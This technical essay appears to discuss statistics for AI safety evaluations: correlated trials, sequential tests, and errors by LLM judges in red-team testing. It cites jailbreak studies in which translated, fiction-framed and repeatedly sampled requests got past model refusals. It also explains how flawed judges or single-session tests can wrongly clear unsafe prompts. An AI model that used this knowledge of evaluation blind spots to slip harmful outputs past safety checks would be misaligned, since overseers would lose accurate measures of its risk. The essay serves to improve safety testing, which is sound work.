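The simplest case is duplication. If the serving software uses the same random seed for every request, or a cache returns a stored response, 299 trials may be one response counted 299 times. A cache that stores only the model's calculations for the prompt is harmless, because the software still draws each response afresh. Broadwater checked for duplicates in the calibration run and reports exactly 100 unique samples for every prompt and temperature. The check probably counted records rather than distinct texts, since models tend to give identical responses at temperature 0. Even distinct texts wouldn't prove independence, because differently worded responses can fail for the same reason.

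Memory is another source of dependence. A chatbot that keeps its earlier responses in context may comply again because it complied before. Agents can also leave traces in their tools. The AI company Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. If the tester doesn't reset the database, the reservation from one successful run can make every later run look successful. Trials on one machine also share its computing resources. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a 6-percentage-point gap in scores between the set-ups with the most and least generous resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for coding agents.

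The served model can change during a test. InfoQ (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Anthropic's Claude models in August and early September 2025. Routing was "sticky", so a faulty server that handled one request would probably handle the follow-ups too. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), three product changes in spring 2026 each affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, although the model's weights stayed the same.

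Finally, evaluators may count paraphrases of one request as separate prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace (2026)* avoids this by treating a prompt, its paraphrases and all the responses to them as one group. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies the same reasoning to human attackers. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial.

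### Independence, exchangeability and a constant failure rate

Trials are independent if the results of some don't change the probabilities for the others. They are exchangeable if reordering a sequence of results doesn't change its probability, so that fail-pass-pass is as likely as pass-pass-fail. They have a constant conditional failure rate if the next trial fails with the same probability whatever the earlier results were.

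Four prompts show how these conditions differ. The last column gives a weaker condition, which matters for betting tests.

| Behaviour of the prompt | Independent | Exchangeable | Constant conditional rate | Conditional rate never below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every trial fails with probability 5% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The rate alternates between 2% and 8% | Yes | No | No | No |
| The rate is 0% for the whole session or 10% for the whole session, with equal probability | No | Yes | No | No |
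| The rate is 5% at first and after a pass, and 20% after a failure | No | No | No | Yes |

Pass-fail trials are independent if their conditional rate is constant, but scores on a scale can be dependent even when their conditional average is constant. For example, the next score might always be 0.05 after a score of 0, and either 0 or 1, with an average of 0.05, after any other score. The next score then averages 0.05 whatever the previous score was, but its distribution depends on the previous score.

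Pilditch's optstop requires trials to be exchangeable within each group of prompts, but exchangeable trials can still be strongly correlated. Bruno de Finetti proved that an endless exchangeable series of pass-fail trials behaves as if someone first drew a failure rate at random and then ran independent trials at that rate. The third prompt in the table is an example, since each session keeps whichever rate it starts with.

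### The design effect

Suppose n trials come in groups of m, such as sessions or families of paraphrases. Each trial has variance v = θ(1 − θ), where θ is the average rate over all groups, and any two trials in the same group have correlation ρ. The variance of the number of failures in a group is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The sum of m independent trials would have a variance of mv, so correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The statistician Leslie Kish called this factor the design effect. Dividing the total number of trials, n, by it gives the effective sample size. With 20 trials per group and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so 2,000 trials give as much information as about 300 independent ones.

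ρ is the intraclass correlation, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models (2026)* defines as the share of the total variance that lies between groups. As m grows, the effective size of a group approaches 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.3, a group is never worth more than 3.3 independent trials, however long the evaluator continues.

The earlier formula for dividing a budget between prompts and repeats is the same calculation with prompts as the groups. In the population where 90% of prompts fail 0.1% of the time and 10% fail half the time, ρ is 0.46. Running 50 trials on each of 20 prompts therefore gives 1,000 trials, but they estimate the overall rate only about as precisely as 42 independent trials would. This correction applies to claims about the overall rate. The trials on any one prompt can still be independent given that prompt, in which case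 all 50 count towards estimating its θ.

### Correlations in language-model evaluations

*Who Gets Named (2026)*, a study of when language models name particular people in their answers, measured a correlation of 0.258 between responses to the same prompt. With 20 responses to each prompt, its 2,400 trials had an effective sample size of 407.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for related questions, using results from Anthropic's models. The adjusted standard errors were 3.05 times as large as the ordinary ones on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, and 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. On MGSM, which translates each of 250 mathematics questions into ten languages, they were 1.88 times as large. Squaring these ratios gives the design effects, from which the correlations can be approximated.

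Correlations are even higher when a model judges the same response repeatedly. For *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) collected 52,500 judgments from seven open-weight models, with ten ratings per item.

| Source | Group | ρ | Nominal size | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Gets Named* | 20 responses to a prompt | 0.26 | 2,400 | 407 |
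| Miller, MGSM | One question in ten languages | about 0.28 | 2,500 | about 700 |
| Miller, DROP | About 16 questions on a passage | about 0.5 | 9,622 | about 1,000 |
| Miller, RACE-H | Three or four questions on a passage | about 0.1 | 3,498 | about 2,900 |
| Zhang and Martinez | Ten ratings of one item | 0.50 to 0.93 | 10 | 1.07 to 1.81 |

These figures are only a rough guide to the correlation in a safety test, because none of them measures failures on harmful prompts. MGSM is probably the closest to a set of paraphrases, since each group contains the same question in different words.

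The design effect can also adjust the error in the wrong direction. *Who Gets Named* points out that when several models answer the same prompts, the shared differences between prompts cancel out when the models are compared. This makes the comparison more precise than one between independent samples, so inflating its error would be a mistake.

Published safety results often omit the information a reader needs to correct for correlated trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found none that reported the dependence between trials. One of its examples is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. If one such response was enough to count a prompt, between 4 and 20 of the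 1,640 responses were failures, so the failure rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

### A session that is either good or bad

Even a small correlation can make a test useless if all the trials share one group. For example, a prompt might never fail in half of its sessions but fail 10% of the time in the other half, perhaps because sticky routing sends those sessions to a faulty server. The average failure rate is 5%, so the SPRT for 1% against 5% should clear the prompt in about 5% of evaluations.

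If an evaluator instead runs the whole test in one session, the test clears the prompt in about half of evaluations, ten times the intended rate. In a good session every trial passes, so the test always clears the prompt at trial 72. In a bad session it clears the prompt 0.1% of the time. The sequential stopping rule isn't the cause, because a fixed test that requires 59 straight passes also clears the prompt about half the time. Stricter error limits wouldn't help either, because every trial in a good session passes, however many the test requires.

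The correlation in this example is only 0.053. The two rates are each 5 percentage points from the average, so the variance between sessions is 0.05² = 0.0025, out of a total variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. A session of any length gives at most as much information about the average rate as 19 independent trials.

The test's result is correct for this session, where the failure rate is below 5%, but it is a mistake to apply it to sessions the evaluator never opened. Opening more sessions fixes this. The next table shows how many trials the evaluator needs if they clear a prompt only when every trial passes, and false clearances must stay at or below 5%.

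| Sessions | Trials in each | Total trials |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | No number is enough | – |
| 5 | 22 | 110 |
| 10 | 7 | 70 |
| 59 | 1 | 59 |

With four sessions, there is a 6.25% chance that all of them are good, and running more trials within those sessions doesn't reduce that chance. Five sessions are enough only because half of all sessions are bad in this example. If 5% of sessions always failed and the rest never did, the average failure rate would be the same, but the evaluator would need 59 sessions, no matter how many trials each contained.

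### What a betting test tolerates

Betting tests don't need independent trials. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas require only that the expected result of the next trial, given the earlier ones, stays constant. For a one-sided test, *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests (2026)* allows this expectation to vary as long as it stays on the tested hypothesis's side of the limit. A betting test of "the failure rate is at least 5%" is therefore valid if, whenever that claim is true, the failure rate given the earlier results is at least 5% on every trial.

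The prompt that fails 5% of the time after a pass and 20% after a failure meets this condition. Its trials are dependent, but every bet is fair or unfavourable to the bettor, so the 5% limit on false clearances still holds. The SPRT's lower boundary has the same protection, because it amounts to the same bet with a threshold of 19 instead of 20.

The two-state session doesn't meet the condition. The failure rate is 5% on the first trial, but each pass makes it more likely that the session is a good one. The rate given the past is

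0.1 × 0.9^n / (1 + 0.9^n)

after n straight passes. This is 4.7% after one pass, 2.6% after ten and 1.1% after 20. From the second trial onwards, the bets favour the bettor, and in every good session the wealth passes 20 at trial 73. The betting test therefore falsely clears the prompt about as often as the SPRT does, if the claim concerns the average over sessions.

Other methods support claims about the trials that took place. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices (2025)* gives intervals for the running average of the conditional rates, which don't have to be constant. In a good session, that average is 0.9% after 73 passes, so an interval below 5% would be correct. But it wouldn't apply to another session, or to the same session after an update. If a model never fails for 73 trials and then starts to fail 10% of the time, the verdict could be correct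 for those 73 trials but already out of date.

### Classical results on the SPRT

Statisticians have studied the SPRT with dependent trials for decades, mostly for cases where the tester knows the form of the dependence. The test then adds up log-likelihood ratios that take the earlier results into account. *Sequential tests for normal Markov sequence* covers measurements that each depend on the previous one with a known correlation. Subtracting the part of each measurement predicted by the previous one leaves independent terms, so Wald's theory applies unchanged.

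Wald and Wolfowitz's proof that the SPRT is optimal does not apply under more general dependence. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) describes a partial substitute, a 1981 theorem by Tze Leung Lai. If the average evidence per trial settles quickly enough at a fixed non-zero value under each hypothesis, an SPRT that uses the correct joint likelihood needs close to the fewest possible trials as the error limits approach zero.

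The two-state session fails Lai's condition. Suppose the acceptable prompt also has two kinds of session, with rates of 0% and 2%, and an average of 1%. After n straight passes, the likelihood ratio between the unacceptable prompt and the acceptable one is

(1 + 0.9^n) / (1 + 0.98^n).

The likelihood ratio falls to about 0.67 after 24 passes and then rises back towards 1, because a good session looks the same under both hypotheses. Clearing the prompt requires a ratio of 1/19 (0.053) or lower. A test with the right likelihood therefore never clears the prompt on passes from one session, whereas the ordinary SPRT clears it after 72 passes.

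*Cluster designs to assess the prevalence of acute malnutrition* (Olives, Pagano and colleagues, 2009) simulated a Wald-type test that ignores correlation. The test sampled children in groups of three, up to 67 groups, to decide whether an area's malnutrition rate was 10% or 5%. A false clearance meant declaring an area with 10% malnutrition to be below the emergency threshold.

| Correlation within groups | Correlation between groups | False clearances |
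|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 10.3% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 15.8% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 40.1% |

Correlation within small, independent groups does little harm. With a correlation of 0.05 in groups of three, for example, the design effect is only 1.1. But if the same correlation extends across all the groups, the whole survey behaves like one large group, much as a single session does, so even a weak influence on the entire test is a problem.

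Ignoring dependence can also slow a test down. *Distributed Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Dependent Sensor Observations (2019)* compared two SPRTs for combining signals from several sensors, with both error limits set at 1%. When the readings were dependent only if a signal was present, the test that ignored the dependence missed 12.5% of signals and took about 12.5 steps on average, while the test that modelled it missed 0.4% and took 2.6 steps, because the dependence was evidence of a signal.

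*Markov sequential pattern recognition* suggests adjusting the SPRT by the effective amount of independent information when a full model is not available. One simple version divides the running sum by the design effect. In the two-state session, the adjusted sum could not fall below −0.78 however many trials passed, so the test would correctly not clear the prompt. This is only an approximation, and the evaluator has to know ρ.

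### Resetting and randomising

The most reliable remedy is to remove the dependence by starting a new session for every trial, turning off memory and response caches, using a new random seed and restoring the tools to their original state. With one trial in each randomly chosen session, the two-state prompt gives independent trials at exactly 5%, and the SPRT works as designed. Clearing a prompt then takes at least 72 sessions, which is very little work for short replies but a lot for an agent that needs a new virtual machine each time.

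Resetting also changes what the test measures. If real users will have long conversations with a model that remembers them, the failure rate in new sessions may be the wrong rate to measure. Test sessions should then resemble real ones, and the evaluator must account for the correlation within each session.

Randomising the order of prompts prevents a change in the served model from affecting some prompts more than others. If the model changes during the test, the result still describes a mixture of versions. Spreading the sessions over several days and servers makes this mixture more representative, but takes longer and can't cover changes made after the test.

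### Treating the session as the unit

When resets take a lot of time or compute, the evaluator can run several trials in each session and count each session as one observation. The betting test accepts any score from 0 to 1, so the share of failures in a session can replace a single pass-or-fail result. If the sessions are independent and their lengths are fixed in advance, the guarantee covers the average failure rate, even if trials within a session depend on each other.

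For a limit of 5% and the earlier bet on 1%, a session with failure share Y multiplies the wealth by 1 + 0.842 × (0.05 − Y). A clean session multiplies it by 1.042, the same as a single pass, so the prompt still needs 73 clean sessions. The extra trials help when there are failures. One failure in a session of 20 leaves the wealth unchanged, whereas a failure in a single-trial session cuts it to a fifth.

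If the goal is to estimate the average rate, the earlier formula for the best number of repeats still applies, with sessions in place of prompts. In the two-state example, if opening a session uses as much of the budget as ten trials, the best session length is about 13 trials.

### Clustered errors and hierarchical models

Clustered standard errors are the simplest correction for data already collected. With groups of equal size, the evaluator averages the results in each group and calculates the standard error from the spread of those averages. Suppose that in 20 sessions of 100 trials, half the sessions have no failures and the other half have ten each. Treating all 2,000 trials as independent gives a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, while using the session averages gives 1.1. Software such as *evalci (2026)*, a Python library for comparing models, makes the same correction by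 resampling whole groups.

This method needs many groups. *GYROval (2026)*, a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a standard minimum of about 50 and reports that with 11 to 20 groups a nominal 5% test gives false positives 8% to 12% of the time. The method also wrongly estimates the error as zero when no trial fails, because every group then has the same average.

A hierarchical model, which optstop also uses, can work with fewer groups, but its results depend on the distribution it assumes for the groups' failure rates. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation (2026)* notes that such a model uses one variance for all groups, whereas clustered standard errors remain valid if some groups are much more correlated than others. When Zhang and Martinez used a model that treated repeated ratings as independent given the true label, its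 95% intervals for the judge's false acceptance rate missed the value from human labels in all 42 settings. Adding one parameter for the correlation raised coverage to 90% on the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

The choice of assumption matters most when every trial passes. The next table gives the 95% upper bound on the average failure rate after 2,000 passing trials in 100 independent groups of 20.

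| Assumption about trials in the same group | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.15% |
| ρ = 0.3, with group rates that follow a Beta distribution | 0.52% |
| ρ = 0.3, with groups that either never fail or fail about 30% of the time | 0.90% |
| None | 3.0% |

Putting the effective sample size of about 300 into the exact formula gives a bound of 1.0%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* advises against this because the formula requires a whole number of independent trials. It recommends modeling the correlation instead, for example with the Beta distribution in the second row. But 2,000 passes contain no information about how failures would cluster, so the evaluator has to estimate ρ from other data, such as a pilot on prompts that fail more often. Without such data, the evaluator should report the 3.0% bound, which assumes only that the 100 groups are independent.

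## When the judge makes mistakes

The calculations so far treat every label as correct, but the judge misses some failures and flags some harmless responses. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it labels as failures, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real passes that it labels as failures. A "real" failure is one that careful human reviewers would call a failure, although reviewers sometimes disagree.

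### The judged failure rate

A judged failure can arise in two ways. Either the response fails, with probability θ, and the judge catches it, or the response passes, with probability 1 − θ, and the judge flags it anyway. Adding the two gives

judged failure rate = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × θ.

If the trials are independent and the judge treats each response separately, the judged labels are independent pass-fail results with the judged failure rate. The SPRT, the betting tests and confidence sequences therefore keep their guarantees, but only for that rate. Running more trials makes the estimate of that rate more precise but does not bring the rate closer to θ.

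Two examples show how judge errors affect the SPRT that tests a failure rate of 1% against 5%. If the judge has an FPR of 2% and a TPR of 90%, a good prompt that fails 0.5% of the time has a judged failure rate of 2% + 88% × 0.5%, or about 2.4%. If the judge never flags a harmless response but catches only half of the failures, a bad prompt that fails 5% of the time has a judged failure rate of 2.5%.

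| Judge | True θ | Judged rate | Chance of clearing with correct labels | Chance of clearing with this judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR 2%, TPR 90% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 99.7% | about 56% |
| FPR 0%, TPR 50% | 5% | 2.5% | 5% | 54% |

Both judged rates are close to the rate at which the test's running sum tends neither to rise nor to fall, so in both cases the test is almost equally likely to reach either verdict. At this failure rate, the first judge flags about 24 of every 1,000 responses, and only four or five of those are real failures, even though the judge sounds accurate.

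### Translating the limit

If the evaluator knows the judge's two rates, they can apply the same formula to p0 and p1 and test the judged labels against the translated rates. The error guarantees then apply to θ again. The test needs more trials because the judge's mistakes reduce the average evidence per trial, which is the KL divergence between the translated rates.

| | Correct labels | FPR 2%, TPR 90% | FPR 0%, TPR 50% |
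|---|---|---|---|
| Rates to test | 1% and 5% | 2.88% and 6.4% | 0.5% and 2.5% |
| Evidence per trial when θ = 1% | 0.0247 | 0.0129 | 0.0122 |
| Average trials when θ = 1% | 107 | 206 | 218 |
| Evidence per trial when θ = 5% | 0.0413 | 0.0166 | 0.0204 |
| Average trials when θ = 5% | 64 | 160 | 130 |

A judge that catches half of the failures roughly doubles the number of trials needed at any low limit. False positives increase that number more as the limit falls, because both translated rates approach the FPR and become hard to tell apart. In the test of 0.1% against 1%, the judge with an FPR of 2% raises the average from 393 trials to about 2,140 when θ is 0.1%. Once both true failure rates are far below the FPR, dividing them by 10 multiplies the number of trials by almost 100.

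At such limits, the evaluator also needs to know the FPR precisely. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the FPR shifts the estimate of θ by about the same amount. Estimating an FPR of 2% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 19,600 real passes with human labels.

Having a person check every response that the judge flags is usually much less work. This removes the false positives, so only the TPR of 90% still affects the result, and the rates to test become 0.9% and 4.5%. When θ is 1%, the test takes about 119 trials on average instead of 206, and the person reads only three or four responses.

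### Estimating the judge's error rates

Evaluators rarely know the judge's rates exactly. *Noisy but Valid* estimates them from a small calibration set, a random sample of responses that both people and the judge have labelled. The estimated TPR is the share of the human-labelled failures that the judge also flags, and the estimated FPR is the share of the human-labelled passes that it flags. The method translates the limit L into L′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × L, then clears the model if the judge flags less than

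L′ − 1.645 √( L′(1 − L′)/n_J + L² TPR(1 − TPR)/n_1 + (1 − L)² FPR(1 − FPR)/n_0 )

of a larger set of n_J responses. Here n_1 and n_0 are the numbers of failures and passes in the calibration set, and 1.645 is the normal quantile for a 5% error rate. The first term under the root allows for chance in the large set, and the other two allow for chance in the estimates of the TPR and FPR.

Suppose the limit is 25%, the judge labels 10,000 responses, and the calibration set has 20 failures and 80 passes. If the judge flags 18 of the failures and eight of the passes, its estimated flag rates are 90% for failures and 10% for passes, and L′ is 30%. The model then clears if the judge flags less than 25.0% of the large set, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 18.7%. With the 100 human labels alone, the model would have to show a failure rate below 17.9%, so the 10,000 judge labels raise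 the threshold by less than one percentage point. If the evaluator knew the judge's flag rates exactly, a model could clear with a failure rate of up to 24.1%.

The paper calls this last difference the "oracle gap". In the example, about 98% of the variance under the root comes from the calibration set, so adding judge labels hardly helps. The paper proves that as the number of judge labels grows, the false-alarm rate falls to zero if the evaluator knows the judge's rates, but not if the evaluator estimates them from a calibration set of fixed size. Restricting the estimates to a plausible range narrows the gap, especially with fewer than about 50 human labels, but a wrong range can make the test invalid.

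#### When the judge beats human labels alone

For large samples, the paper shows that the method raises fewer false alarms than a test on the human labels alone only if

(TPR − FPR)² > [ L² TPR(1 − TPR)/θ + (1 − L)² FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − θ) ] / [θ(1 − θ)],

where θ is now the model's overall failure rate. This condition is hard to meet when failures are rare. For a limit of 5% and a true rate of 1%, the judge with an FPR of 2% and a TPR of 90% gives 0.77 on the left and 4.1 on the right. The evaluator would do better to ignore it and use only the human labels. Even a judge with no false positives would have to catch more than 96% of failures to be worth using, because the calibration set contains so few failures from which to estimate the TPR.

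The experiments covered much higher failure rates. For two datasets of online comments, Jigsaw and Hate Speech Offensive, the models under test were small classifiers, and a failure was a wrong label. The third dataset, SafeRLHF, has human safety labels for responses from Alpaca 7B, an early open-weight model. The judges were open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. In 1,000 repetitions per setting, false clearances stayed near or below 5%, and the method beat human labels alone when the judge was good. In simulations, false clearances stayed below 5% even when the judge flagged 70% of real passes, though the test then cleared far fewer good models.

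On Jigsaw, the paper combined two judges and counted a failure only if both flagged it. It reports that this raised the true positive rate and lowered the false positive rate compared with single prompts. But requiring both judges to agree can't raise the true positive rate above either judge's own, so any such rise must have another cause. An evaluator who adopts this rule should expect fewer false positives and more missed failures.

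#### The finite-sample claim

The paper's theorem bounds the rate of false clearances by 5% plus a term that shrinks with the square root of each sample size. It gives no value for that term, so the result is weaker than the finite-sample guarantee the paper describes. The threshold also uses normal quantiles, which are unreliable when the calibration set contains only a few failures.

Suppose the limit is 5%, the model fails exactly 5% of the time, and the judge catches half of the failures and has no false positives. A calibration set of 100 responses contains five failures on average. If the judge catches all five, the estimated TPR is 100% and its variance term is zero, so the method treats the estimate as certain even though the true TPR is 50%. If the judge catches four of the five, the method still clears the model about half the time. Overall, with 10,000 judge labels and five failures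 in the calibration set, the method falsely clears the model about 11% of the time. The paper notes that its approximation may be poor for rare failures and suggests using exact Clopper–Pearson bounds instead.

In one example from the paper, a small calibration set led the method to clear a classifier that was wrong 41% of the time, when the limit was 30%. Among 25 human-labelled tweets, the judge caught all eight errors but also flagged nine of the 17 correct labels. This gave an estimated FPR of 53%, which raised the translated limit to 67%. The judge flagged 44.7% of the large set, so the classifier passed, although it would not have passed on the human labels alone. The evaluator could have noticed the problem, because 44.7% is below the estimated FPR, which implies a negative failure rate.

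The test also assumes a sample size fixed in advance. Checking the threshold after every judge label would raise the false-clearance rate, as it does with the ordinary bound.

A simpler method is exact and allows sequential checks. False positives can only raise the judged rate, so that rate is at least TPR × θ, and the evaluator needs only a lower bound on the TPR to limit false clearances. If the judge catches all of 72 known failures, the TPR is at least 95% with 97.5% confidence. The evaluator can then run a betting test of the judged labels against 95% of the limit, and clear the prompt when the wealth reaches 40. Each step has an error rate of at most 2.5%, so the false clearance rate is at most 5%. The FPR affects only the number of false alarms. This guarantee requires the 72 known failures to resemble the ones the prompt under test would produce.

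### Prediction-powered evaluation

Prediction-powered inference uses the same two sets of labels without estimating the TPR and FPR separately. It starts with the share of responses that the judge flags, then corrects it by the average difference between human and judge labels on the responses that have both:

estimate = λ × (judge's average on the large set) + average of (human label − λ × judge label).

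The weight λ determines how much the estimate relies on the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is right on average for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased, and that a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as one from human labels alone. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, found that intervals based on uncorrected predictions missed the true value in every application tested. Evaluators who treat predictions as correct labels also choose samples that are too small, according to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026).

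How much the judge can reduce the variance depends on how often the model fails. If the model fails 30% of the time, the judge with an FPR of 2% and a TPR of 90% can cut the variance by up to 80%. If the model fails 0.5% of the time, the same judge can cut it by at most 16%, with λ near 0.18. Relying fully on the judge (λ = 1) would then make the variance four times as large as with human labels alone, because most disagreements between the judge's labels and the human labels are false positives. In the experiments in *Noisy but Valid*, prediction-powered tests usually raised fewer false alarms than the paper's own method, especially with poor judges, but none matched a test that was given the judge's true rates.

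#### Versions that allow early stopping

The standard prediction-powered tests use a normal approximation at a fixed sample size, so they don't allow repeated checks. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (Park, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) turns the estimate into a betting test called R-AutoEval+. Each step combines one human label with judge labels for a fixed number of new responses, and the bettor wagers that the combined score will fall below the limit. The bettor splits the starting money among several values of λ from 0 to 1. Values whose bets earn more hold a growing share of the money, so the test relies less on a judge that proves inaccurate.

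In a simulation with a failure rate of 10% and a limit of 12%, most of the wealth moved to λ near 0.9 when the judge was right 99% of the time, to 0.5 when it was right 90% of the time, and to 0 when it was right 70% of the time. Park and colleagues also used the test to find the most compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B whose performance on trivia questions fell by at most 10%. Versions chosen by the raw averages of either human or judge labels exceeded this limit, while those chosen by the betting tests stayed within it. With a good judge, R-AutoEval+ found smaller versions than a test on human labels alone, and with a poor judge it did about as well as that test. The proof that R-AutoEval+ needs no more human labels than the alternatives holds only as the permitted error rate approaches zero.

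Park and colleagues state their guarantee for a fixed number of human labels. Each bet depends only on earlier results, so by Ville's inequality the guarantee also holds when the evaluator checks the result after every human label, provided the number of judge labels per human label stays fixed.

In another method, from *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025), the judge labels every response and a person checks each one with a known probability. When a person checks a response, the method corrects the wealth by the difference between the two labels, divided by that probability. The result is an e-process, so it is valid at any stopping time. However, large bets require a high probability of checking. With the earlier bet on 1% against a limit of 5%, a person would have to check at least 81% of the responses. Smaller bets allow fewer checks per response but need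 more responses.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) also chooses responses for human checks at random. The probability of a check can depend on all earlier results, as long as the checks stay within a long-run budget. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) builds confidence sequences from pairs of bets as people audit existing labels.

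| Method | How people label | Valid if checked after every label |
|---|---|---|
| *Noisy but Valid* | One calibration set | No |
| Standard prediction-powered tests | One random sample | No |
| Park and colleagues | One at a time, each with a fixed number of judge labels | Yes |
| Csillag and colleagues | Random checks with a minimum probability | Yes |
| *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* | Random checks within a long-run budget | Yes |
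| *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* | One audit at a time | Yes |

*CELEUS* also allows repeated checks, but the evaluator can choose whether a person or a model provides the labels. If a model does, the interval covers the average score assigned by that judge model.

#### Why judges save few human labels when failures are rare

Suppose a prompt fails 5% of the time and the judge catches none of the failures. The judge's labels then look the same as for a prompt that never fails, so only human labels can distinguish the two. Ruling out this possibility with at most a 5% chance of error takes 59 human-labelled passes, however many responses the judge has labelled.

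The sequential methods can't avoid this minimum. If neither the judge nor the reviewers find any failures, a betting test on human labels alone needs 59 labels to show that the failure rate is below 5%. R-AutoEval+ with ten values of λ needs about 78, even with the largest safe bets, and full reliance on the judge needs 119. Csillag and colleagues' method, with human checks on 10% of responses, needs about 600 responses, or about 60 human labels. They report that their method often cut the cost of data by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but their case studies estimated quantities such as the prevalence of diabetes, which is far from rare.

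To clear prompts with fewer human labels, the evaluator has to estimate the judge's TPR from failures found elsewhere. These are much easier to collect than failures on a safe prompt, but the evaluator must assume the judge catches both kinds equally often.

### Why repeats may not average the errors away

That assumption can fail because judges tend to score particular kinds of answer wrongly. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared three automatic judges on 50 harmful requests to each of three small open-weight models. For requests translated into languages with little training data, a judge that looks only for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of cases as successes, while a Qwen3 model with written scoring instructions counted 2.7%. When the researchers read 50 of the final responses from one model, they found that 31 only translated the request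 back into English. For requests framed as fiction, a fine-tuned classifier counted no successes and the Qwen3 judge counted 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong, since judges may define success differently.

Two judges with the same average error rate can therefore produce very different results. Suppose 1,000 prompts never fail, the average FPR is 1%, and the evaluator selects and retests suspicious prompts, as in the earlier search for the worst ones. If the FPR is 1% on every prompt, almost no prompts fail the retest. But if the judge wrongly marks half of the responses to 20 prompts as failures and makes no mistakes on the others, all 20 fail the retest. Selection and bandit methods send more trials to these prompts, and the new trials appear to confirm the mistake.

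Missed failures can also be concentrated on some prompts. A TPR of 90% may mean that the judge misses one failure in ten on every prompt, or that it misses every failure on some prompts. If the judge misses every failure on a prompt, that prompt passes the SPRT after 72 trials even if every response is harmful. The translated limit doesn't prevent this, because a pooled calibration set gives only an average TPR. That average can support a claim about the overall failure rate if the calibration responses come from the same mix of prompts as the test, but not a claim about each prompt.

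Asking the judge about the same response again reduces only the random part of its error. If a judge has an independent 10% chance of being wrong on each call, a majority vote of three calls is wrong 2.8% of the time. But if the judge misreads a response on every call, the vote is wrong too. Zhang and Martinez collected highly correlated ratings, which were closer to the second case.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton treat dividing repeated judge calls among responses as a bandit problem. Their method gives more calls to responses whose scores vary most, much like Neyman allocation. With a budget of B calls, the worst error in any response's average score is at most about √(Σσ²/B), up to logarithmic factors, where σ² is the variance of the judge's scores for one response. On a dataset of rated answers, this worst error was significantly smaller than with equal allocation.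 But the method measures error against the judge's own long-run average, which may itself be wrong. If the judge misreads a response the same way every time, its scores don't vary, so the response gets few further calls and keeps its wrong score. To find such errors, the evaluator has to spend part of the budget on human labels.

### False positives over many attempts

False positives matter more when the evaluator counts a prompt as broken after a single judged failure in K trials. If a prompt never fails and the judge's errors are independent with a false positive rate of f, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − (1 − f)^K.

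| Trials on a prompt that never fails | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

To keep this chance below 5% over 100 trials, the FPR has to be below about 0.05%. Confirming an FPR that low takes about 5,800 real passes without a false positive, far more than a typical validation set contains. Fewer prompts are affected if the errors are concentrated on a few of them. For example, a judge that always misjudges responses to one prompt in 100, and makes no other mistakes, wrongly counts 1% of prompts as broken, however many trials are run.

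Nguyen and colleagues also sent each of the 50 requests, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B 100 times. The share of requests with at least one success was 100% according to the refusal-phrase judge, 80% according to the classifier, 50% according to the Qwen3 judge and about 42% according to an informal manual review. If the Qwen3 judge scored all 100 responses and missed no successes, an FPR of about 0.15% would be enough to produce the gap between 42% and 50%.

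*Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) found that success rates under repeated sampling stayed high after correcting for false positives. Two people reviewed 400 responses that the judge had labelled harmful. They agreed with the judge on 59% of the responses from single-response tests, and on 54% of the responses that were the only one flagged among many. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the paper's correction lowered the success rate from 32% to 25% with one response per request, and from 65% to 62% with 50.

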